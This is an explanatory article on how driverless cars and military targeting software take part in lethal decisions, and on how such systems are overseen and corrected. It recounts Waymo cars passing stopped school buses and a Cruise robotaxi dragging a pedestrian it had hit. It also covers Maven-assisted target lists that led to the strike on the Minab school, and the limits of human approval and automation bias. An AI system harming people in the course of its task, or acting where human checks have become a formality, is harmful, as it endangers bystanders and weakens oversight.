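# Life-and-death decisions by AI in driving and weapons targeting, and how machines are corrected after a wrong one

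## What is handed over, and what counts as a regretted decision

Some machines now take part in decisions that can kill people. Driverless taxis decide when to stop and go in several American cities, and armed forces use software to help choose what to strike. People still build these systems and decide where to use them, but in many cases they no longer make the immediate decision, or make it only formally.

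On September 22, 2025, in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. The taxi had no safety operator aboard and hit nobody, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation with that notice.

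On February 28, 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites unnamed officials who blamed a series of failures, including outdated intelligence and too much reliance on a targeting program called Maven Smart System. Palantir, which makes the program, denies that its software was at fault.

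Engineers speak of a system's "decision" when its output determines which of several possible actions follows. They don't mean that the machine thinks or intends anything, and in law the machine decides nothing. The GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts meeting under a UN weapons convention, wrote in its *Rolling text* (2025) that international humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, places obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". People hand over the practical power to determine what happens next.

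### Three ways authority passes to a machine

Designers can make the choice in advance. An engineer writes a rule for a whole class of situations and never sees the particular one in which it takes effect. Waymo, for instance, built features into its software to keep its cars from blocking public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles.

A system can also make the decision in real time. In a self-driving car, software uses sensor data to predict what nearby people and vehicles will do, and the car carries out one of many possible manoeuvres without a person picking it. Someone who activates a weapon that works this way may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains.

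In practice the two mix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why some of its cars passed stopped school buses. Waymo says its software had for some time included a rule against blocking priority vehicles, without causing this problem. Then a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what others on the road would do. Some cars now computed that they were in a school bus's way, and the old rule moved them on. The behaviour resulted from two pieces of engineering that each had a sensible purpose, and nobody at Waymo chose it.

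The most disputed route is nominal approval, in which a person keeps the formal right to say yes or no but lacks the time or the means to disagree. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that before the attack on Iran, Maven did in several minutes much of the target-list preparation that had once taken staff hours. That figure covers only preparation, and nobody has published how long each approving officer had. Still, someone might have noticed a mistake during the hours once spent on preparation.

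Besides time, another factor is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check a person's. The same officials described something close to it when they said that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale information, for reasons that remain unclear.

### Driving levels and operating limits

Regulators and companies describe driving automation using the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. Level 1 adds sustained help with either steering or speed, and Level 2 with both, while the person watches the road throughout. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving. A Level 3 system can still prompt the person to take over, with some notice. A Level 4 system has to manage its own failures and bring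 the car to a safe stop, but it works only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 system has no such restriction.

A system at Levels 3 to 5 is called an automated driving system, or ADS. Its hardware and software do all the driving within set conditions, without relying on a person to take over immediately. Waymo classes its system as Level 4.

A level applies to the feature running at the time, so the same car may be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in a car park. It also describes the role the designers gave each party, whatever that party actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Wherever an organisation relies on someone to check a machine, that person's conduct can similarly differ from their assigned role.

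A Level 4 car may drive itself only within its operating limits (its "operational design domain"), which are the roads, weather, speeds and times that its makers allow. Setting these limits is a safety decision, and narrowing them can be a quick correction when a proper repair is not ready. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, Waymo restricted the weather in which the cars could operate and updated their maps as a stopgap, while its engineers kept working on the remedy.

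The UN experts want similar limits for weapons. Their draft would have states restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out on its own.

### Autonomous weapons and targeting support software

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The experts' draft of December 2025 describes it as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

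A weapon still belongs to this class if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand. In a September 2026 session transcribed by the United Nations, the group's chair said that a system counts even if people specify a category of targets, as long as the system determines which objects within that category to attack. A remotely operated drone falls outside the class when its operator decides on targets and the use of force. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

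This definition has considerable support, but no treaty establishes it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called the characterization in the group's later draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it. A conference in Geneva that November gave the experts two more years to work and left open whether the result will be binding.

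Targeting support software finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve. It is used in the kill chain, the military's name for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Maven is the best-known example. It merges satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar data and signals intelligence, then classifies targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

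The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that published reporting does not establish that software decided on the strike by itself. The American commander in the region has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. By that account, Maven is not an autonomous weapon, however much of the work it does. The distinction depends entirely on a person's approval. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could therefore fail to cover targeting support software, even in a force where that approval had become a formality.

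### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on both cars and weapons describe people's roles by their relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, selects an action and acts.

- A person is **in the loop** when the machine cannot act until that person approves.
- A person is **on the loop** when the machine acts by itself but the person watches and can stop it.
- People are **out of the loop** when nobody can approve or stop the individual act.

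The driver of a Level 2 car is on the loop, while people are out of the loop for most of a Level 4 taxi's manoeuvres.

These positions can change within a minute. On January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in effect in the loop for that one question, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This account is preliminary and comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents.

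So the terms describe a person's position but give very little indication of how good a check that person is. Instead of using them, the UN experts' draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its conditions include that people can deactivate the weapon in time and that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

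A regretted decision is one that the people responsible for the system would not want it to repeat in the same circumstances, whether or not the decision caused harm. A driver who runs a red light and meets no traffic has still decided badly, and the same standard applies to machines.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | The car waits until the school bus has pulled in its stop arm, and the children cross safely. | The car passes a row of parked vehicles slowly, brakes the instant a child runs out, and still hits the child. |
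| **Bad decision** | The car drives around a stopped school bus, and no child is in its path. | The car drives around a stopped school bus and hits a child who is crossing in front of it. |

Both examples in the bottom row are regretted decisions. The Atlanta case was a bad decision with a good outcome.

Real cases can be hard to classify. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV on her way to school, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's defence that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while the company's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is examining how the cars should behave around schools at drop-off time, including whether they keep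 to the speed limit. Waymo could be right about the braking, but the car's earlier speed could still have been a bad decision if it was too fast for a street with children and a crossing guard.

A decision should also be judged by what people could have found out with reasonable effort. It would be unfair to count facts that nobody could have known, but considering only what was on the screen would be too lenient. At Minab, the targeting database still listed a military site, but satellite images had shown signs of a school for years, so it is hard to call the strike a sound decision that turned out badly.

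Counting only collisions would miss early warnings. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations, but no crashes, to its school-bus fault. Rewriting the software after every injury would be the opposite mistake, because it would sometimes change a choice that was right.

### What correction can change

Correction cannot undo the act. It can only change what the same system, and every copy of it, does next.

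Correcting a self-driving fleet differs from correcting a person because the vehicles run copies of the same software. When one person learns to wait for school buses, other drivers don't learn it too, but a software update can correct every vehicle in a fleet. All 3,067 vehicles in Waymo's school-bus recall had the fault, and Waymo updated them all between November 5 and November 17, 2025. In US vehicle law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal admission of a safety defect and its plan to remedy it. The remedy may be a software update that requires no visit to a garage. Updates can also spread new faults. Engineers call it a regression when a new version gets wrong a case that the old software handled correctly, and by Waymo's account the school-bus fault was a regression.

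Installing a correction does not guarantee that it works. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into Waymo and school buses. Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the inquiry concerns the effectiveness of the 2025 recall. This raises the broader question of whether people can reliably correct such a machine.

Who really decides is also unclear. Former military officials have said that humans, not AI, are to blame for Minab, because people maintained the stale data. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle how much choice whoever approved the target still had.

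It is also unclear whether people or machines err more. Waymo's cars had at least two dozen school-bus violations in Austin by January 2026, and the company replied that human drivers there commit more than 10,000 a year, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. These counts can't be compared directly because human drivers vastly outnumber robotaxis. A fair comparison needs a human benchmark, which for crashes is the rate at which human drivers crash in comparable places and conditions.

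Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and blame seems due, but no person meets the usual conditions for blame. For example, the engineer may have written a reasonable rule and the operator may have trusted a system that had worked before, while the machine is not the kind of thing one can punish.

The last question is whether to delegate such decisions at all. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, on ethical as well as legal and humanitarian grounds. Better software might reduce unlawful strikes, but it would not by itself resolve the objection that a machine should never select a person to kill.

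## How a driverless car makes a choice that can kill

A driverless car's software plans a path for the next few seconds, follows it for a fraction of a second, and then plans again. Each cycle has five stages: sensing, recognising objects, predicting what they will do, scoring possible paths, and acting. The later stages largely depend on the earlier ones. If the software loses track of a person while recognising objects, it may give that person no weight when it scores paths.

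### From sensors to steering

Cameras capture colour and detail, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Waymo uses all three, while Tesla uses only cameras.

Software then turns the readings into objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and tries to follow each one from moment to moment. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the sensor fusion encoder does this. It has to be fast because "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car, as Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explained in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

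A second component handles rare and complicated scenes. It is a vision-language model, a network that relates images to words, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, this model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is physically clear.

The third stage predicts where everyone else will go. It produces a set of probabilities, since a cyclist may turn or carry straight on. The car's own speed depends heavily on these predictions. If the software assigns a high probability to a pedestrian having left the lane by the time the car arrives, the car may not slow down.

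Finally, the software compares possible paths, selects one and sends commands to the steering and brakes.

Learned networks now do most of a driverless car's prediction and planning. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows a single "world decoder" that both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own driving actions. A separate onboard layer checks each path before the car follows it, but Waymo does not specify whether this layer uses written rules, more learned models or both. Some written rules remain, including one against blocking priority vehicles, which contributed to the school-bus violations.

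Tesla wants to do without most such rules. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argued in October 2025 that separate modules for perception, prediction and planning make a system cumbersome and limit what it can do, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). Tesla instead trains one network "end to end", from camera images to driving commands. When the network drives wrongly in training, the corrections pass all the way back to the part that processes the images. Elluswamy says a network can learn subtle value judgments this way, such as whether to drive around a puddle, according to Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

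The two companies' approaches are more alike than this suggests. Waymo also trains its components together, passing corrections through the whole chain. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes an experimental model, built by Waymo researchers, that goes directly from camera images and text to a future path. But the system in Waymo's cars also produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which the validation layer can use. A single network produces no such list unless engineers train it to. The list matters after a crash because investigators will want to know whether the software failed to detect a pedestrian or detected her but kept driving.

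### The risk of a path

To compare paths, a planner can give each one a cost for delay, for discomfort and for risk, and select the path with the lowest total. The risk of a path is the sum, over all the collisions that might happen on it, of probability times harm:

**R = p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + … + pₙHₙ**

Here p is the probability of a particular collision, and H is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the greatest harm).

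Suppose that a van stops suddenly in front of a driverless car. If the car brakes, there is a 2% chance that it will still bump into the van and cause a minor injury. If it swerves around the van, there is a 0.1% chance that it will kill a pedestrian whom its sensors cannot see. (These numbers are invented.)

| Path | Probability | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2% | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Swerve | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.001 |

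A car programmed to minimise total risk swerves, because swerving carries half the risk of braking. If it is instead programmed to avoid the worst possible harm, it brakes, because the worst result of braking is a minor injury.

Over a million such cases, braking would cause 20,000 minor collisions and no deaths, while swerving would kill 1,000 people. The first rule selects swerving only because someone has set the harm of a minor collision at a tenth of the harm of a death. The two options would tie if that harm were set at a twentieth, or if the chance of an unseen pedestrian, which the car cannot measure directly, were 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

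The problem with the second rule is that it ignores probability. Almost any movement on a city street could conceivably kill someone, so a car that avoided every such risk would hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

### A planner with stated principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built a planner that combines both rules with several others. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their paper, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, in 2023.

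Their software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to every road user nearby. It estimates harm from the speed and mass of the two parties and the angle and point of impact, using formulas the researchers fitted to American crash data. It uses one formula for pedestrians and cyclists and another for people in vehicles, and does not consider age or gender.

The planner then rules out paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, so the car will stay behind a group of cyclists when overtaking them would be too dangerous. Among the remaining paths, it weighs risk against comfort and progress. If all the paths exceed the limit, it compares them on risk alone.

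Four principles go into the risk score:

- **Total risk:** the planner prefers paths with a low average risk across all road users.
- **Equality:** it penalises large differences in risk between them.
- **Worst harm:** it penalises the greatest harm that could happen, regardless of probability.
- **Responsibility:** it gives somewhat less weight to the risk of people who create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules, but never ignores them completely.

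The car's choice depends heavily on how much weight each principle gets. In the van example, a planner that added up only total risk and worst harm would make the car swerve only if it gave total risk more than 900 times as much weight as worst harm. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose final weights, which they think should come from a social consensus. For their tests, they weighted the principles equally.

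The researchers tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from real traffic and others chosen because they were dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that considered only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, their planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less.

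In the simulated crashes, however, harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in their risk model and the small number of crashes. They left out the responsibility principle because the other road users in the simulation didn't react to the car. Their work shows that engineers can write such principles into a planner, but it is weak evidence that doing so would save lives.

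The trade-offs a commercial system makes are harder to see. Waymo trains its software partly by rewarding and penalising its behaviour in simulation, so the relative importance of a delay and a near miss presumably depends on those rewards and penalties, which the company's account doesn't list.

### The Moral Machine and the German rules

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to find out what trade-offs people want driverless cars to make. The game collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each scenario showed an unavoidable accident in which a driverless car could stay on course or swerve, and players chose who would die. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally.

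People around the world tended to favour saving more lives, saving the young, and saving humans over animals, according to Inside Science. Awad and colleagues found that countries fell into three major clusters, and that the differences between countries correlated with their institutions and culture. The participants were volunteers, so their answers may not represent the public in their countries.

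Germany had already rejected one of the most popular preferences. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission of experts, chaired by a former constitutional court judge. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Like the players, the commission put human life ahead of animals and property, but it strictly prohibited any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental condition.

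The commission also prohibited "offsetting" victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It added that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't. The commission held that a real choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to program it in advance in a way that is beyond ethical question. The heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies" appears in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview that commission member Christoph Lütge gave to his university, TUM.

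It isn't obvious how a planner should follow all of this. In the van example, swerving reduces the total risk but transfers a small risk of death to a bystander. The rule about uninvolved people seems to favour braking, while the permission to reduce injuries could support braking or swerving, depending on whether a death counts for more than several bruises.

### Do such dilemmas matter?

The usual objection is that trolley dilemmas, in which a car must kill one person or another, almost never occur. A cautious car will rarely have only fatal options, and if it did, its software would not know for certain who would die. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving partly agreed. It wanted cars to drive defensively enough to avoid critical situations, and it acknowledged that cars at the time lacked the information they would have in textbook dilemmas.

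A car distributes risk even when it faces no dilemma. If it passes close to a cyclist, its passenger saves a few seconds and the cyclist bears most of the danger. Usually no one is hurt, but a fleet may repeat that choice millions of times. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that governments already make such choices implicitly when they set speed limits and rules on safe distances. On this view, which a European Commission expert group shares, the trolley dilemma is an extreme case of managing risk.

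This reply is convincing and limits what the Moral Machine can contribute. Its players chose between certain deaths, whereas a car's planner mostly chooses between small probabilities of harm. Someone who would save a child over an adult in the game might not want cars to drive closer to adults than to children.

The worst crash in the history of Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors mostly owned, began with an everyday choice about speed.

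### The Cruise crash

Cruise commissioned two investigations into the crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. It released both reports but redacted parts of the technical one (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used them to reconstruct the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He is much more critical of the car's design than the reports are.

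At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the street on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. Its learned prediction model had correctly calculated that she would leave the lane before the car reached her, but Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

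Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The Cruise car's software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its planner checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

The pedestrian landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had started to brake at that moment. Instead, it sent the brake command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. Both findings can be true because software can react faster than people, so the verdict on the car depends heavily on whether it is compared with a human driver or with what its software could have done.

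The front wheel ran over her and the car stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it drove off again with her underneath.

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was, based partly on what the car had hit and on which side, and then selected a way to stop. A frontal impact with a person would have called for an emergency stop. After a side impact, which the software treated as less severe, the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane.

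There are good reasons to pull over. A car that stops in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Under the German rules, a vehicle should also enter a "safe condition" in an emergency without human help. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic could also have influenced the design.

But the procedure relied on wrong information about where the woman was and where the lane ended. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors it used could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The map also had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place, so the software computed that the car still needed to pull over when it was already in that lane. Exponent called the first error the root cause of the movement and the second a contributing factor.

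The failure to recognise her as a person made no difference at this point, because the procedure treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. It allowed for the car having hit someone, but not for that person still being underneath it.

The car dragged her for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of its cameras the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs without classifying them. The car stopped only because her body interfered with a wheel and the software treated the uneven wheel speeds as a malfunction. Otherwise, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

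The risk formula helps to explain what was wrong with the procedure. Even a 1% chance that someone was under the car, multiplied by a harm close to 1, would have meant a risk of about 0.01, five times the risk of braking in the earlier example. Moving a car a few feet at night doesn't seem worth that risk. Exponent found that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

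Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the Cruise robotaxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for their confirmation would have avoided the dragging entirely. A safety driver in the car might also have prevented it, although an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a safety driver on board.

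### What Cruise told the authorities

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. In meetings with regulators that day, staff played or tried to play a video of the full event, but they didn't mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The video Cruise showed journalists and its first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging.

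Cruise's chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event, and the company kept its other driverless cars running in California for three weeks, until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits on October 24. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that had not interviewed the regulators, blamed Cruise's poor leadership and "us versus them" attitude to them, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead them. Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and offered to pay $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). It later accepted a criminal charge over its false report to NHTSA in a deferred prosecution agreement announced by the US Department of Justice. Prosecutors suspend a case under such an agreement as long as the company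 meets their conditions.

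## How software takes part in choosing targets

A driverless car senses its surroundings, chooses a path and acts in a fraction of a second, without anyone approving each move. Armed forces divide the equivalent work among many people, who may take hours or years to do it. Software now does part of that work at nearly every step, from sorting intelligence to steering the missile.

### The kill chain step by step

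American doctrine divides the kill chain for strikes planned in advance into six phases, which Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains. The table lists these phases alongside the account of the Maven Smart System in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), which draws partly on Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

| Phase | What people do | What software does |
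|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Commanders set the aims of the campaign and give guidance on targeting. | Little, as far as public accounts go. |
| Target development | Analysts identify sites, and targeting officers confirm that each one is currently a lawful target. | Combines intelligence, lists possible targets by type and ranks them. |
| Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons to targets. | Suggests weapons, a line of attack and the unit best placed to strike. |
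| Commander's decision | A commander approves or rejects the target, and a military lawyer reviews it. | Shows the target and the options on one screen. |
| Planning and execution | Crews prepare the strike and launch. | Guides the missile to the approved coordinates. |
| Combat assessment | Analysts judge what the strike did. | Reviews damage reports and produces new target lists. |

The second phase matters most for accuracy, because all the later checks can miss a mistake made there. The lawyer and the commander usually work from the same file. If the file lists a school as a naval building, the lawyer may correctly conclude that a naval building is a lawful target. Just Security argues that a legal review based on the old data would not have revealed the error at Minab.

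### Defensive systems that fire on incoming objects

Some defensive weapons complete most of these phases in seconds. In its automatic mode, the US Navy's Phalanx gun detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires without waiting for approval, because the crew has no time to discuss a missile that close. People decide when to switch that mode on. Phalanx is therefore an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, although its designers meant it for use against missiles and aircraft. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground, but an operator authorises the launch of interceptors.

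The use of such defences is well documented. In June 2025, for instance, American and Israeli crews fired many interceptors at Iranian missiles. But governments rarely publish which mode a battery was operating in, so outsiders can't check how many of those launches a person approved.

In the best-known disaster involving a defensive system, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had labelled the plane with the icon of an Iranian fighter jet. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, calls automation bias a primary cause, since the crew fired despite data that contradicted the label. The Navy's own investigation, however, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, and that the captain might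 not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The crew seem to have trusted the system's label but disregarded its altitude data.

### Drones that finish an attack after losing their operator

Radio jamming in Ukraine has created demand for drones that can complete an attack without a radio link. The operator selects a vehicle or position on the video feed and locks on to it. If jamming cuts the connection, software on the drone keeps the target in view and steers towards it. Manufacturers call this terminal guidance. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year.

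In an attack like this, a person has still selected the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon as long as it stays with that target. If it loses a truck behind some trees and locks on to a different truck, the software has in effect selected a new target. Nobody outside the companies and armies involved knows how often that happens.

There is much less evidence for drones that find their own targets from the start. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. This is Ukraine's account of an enemy weapon, and a drone's components can't establish whether it chose its own target in a given attack. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data link, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone in that mode.

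### The Maven Smart System

Targeting support software works earlier in the kill chain and leaves the attack itself to people. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project that used computer vision to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Palantir has since developed it into the system at the centre of American targeting, with more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times. Stanley told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders once had to consult "eight or nine systems" but could now use one to identify a target, select a way to attack it and order the strike.

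Maven combines databases, maps, image recognition and, since late 2024, a language model, Anthropic's Claude. The military has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A commander can ask Maven for a list of, say, radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance, and get a new list within minutes of a strike.

People still produce much of the data that targeting software uses. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, typically build the target databases in Maven, a former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. This makes it hard to interpret the claim, repeated in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that Claude suggested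 roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. It could mean that the model found the targets itself or that it sorted sites human analysts had put in the databases years before.

There is clearer evidence that Maven cut target preparation from hours to minutes, though almost all of it comes from people inside the system. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, and Maven probably helped make that pace possible. The count does not separate correct targets from mistaken ones, and Klare notes that news organisations documented destroyed civilian sites among them.

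### Lavender and the Gospel

Before Minab, the most detailed allegations about targeting support software came out of Israel's war in Gaza. They concern the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which reportedly rates individual people.

In 2023 the Israeli military described the Gospel on its website as a program for producing targets quickly, with an analyst checking each recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet that year that the machine had generated 100 targets in one day, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza.

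Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the program learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data, then looked for similar characteristics among Gaza's population and gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

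The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called the program a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must verify each target independently. In February 2025 it acknowledged that AI-enabled systems help its analysts identify targets, and repeated that people examine those targets separately.

Part of this dispute is about words, since a list of scores for a whole population is both a database and a set of predictions about who is a militant. The factual disagreement is over how carefully anyone checked the names, and only internal records could settle it. Crootof worries about confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts to fit what one already believes. An officer who expects to find militants may read ambiguous evidence as a sign that someone is one, and a program that supplies thousands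 of names gives him many more chances to do so.

### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The watchtowers near the building were gone, The New York Times (2026) found, and its walls had been painted blue and pink and a sports field marked on the asphalt. The work appears to have been complete by 2017. The school was also easy to find online, where it had posted dozens of photographs of its pupils.

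In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the warning never reached the people who drew up the strike list.

The Defense Intelligence Agency gave US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, outdated data that still labelled the building as a military site. In March 2026 investigators did not yet fully understand how the data had reached Centcom.

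Before the war, analysts had tried to update their records, starting with mobile and more threatening sites, but had not finished with fixed ones, according to a CNN report summarised by Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. The databases carried warnings that some records were old and needed review. Three people told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

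The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. Staff fed the Minab record into Maven with many others, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials later told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site, partly because the Pentagon had cut most of those jobs.

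The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the databases already showed warnings, staff did not need Maven to discover that the records were old. Perhaps the warnings stayed in the databases and did not appear on planners' screens, which would point to a fault in how the systems were connected. Or perhaps commanders saw the warnings and junior staff did not, which would mean that people had knowingly accepted the risk.

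American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Many people worked in parallel and had prepared some of the targets earlier, so this average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. Under US procedures, staff should have rechecked the site in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike if anyone had flagged it as a school, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), a summary of Semafor's reporting.

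The missiles struck at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, during lessons. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents to ask them to come. The next missile hit that room. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound, while the Los Angeles Times reports two.

The missiles probably went where their operators had sent them. Commercial satellite images show damage to several buildings in the neighbouring military complex. According to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), the damage suggests a precision strike that may have relied on outdated information.

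The exact death toll is still uncertain. The monitoring group Airwars (2026), which used dozens of sources to identify victims by name, counted at least 157 dead. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, a total of 182.

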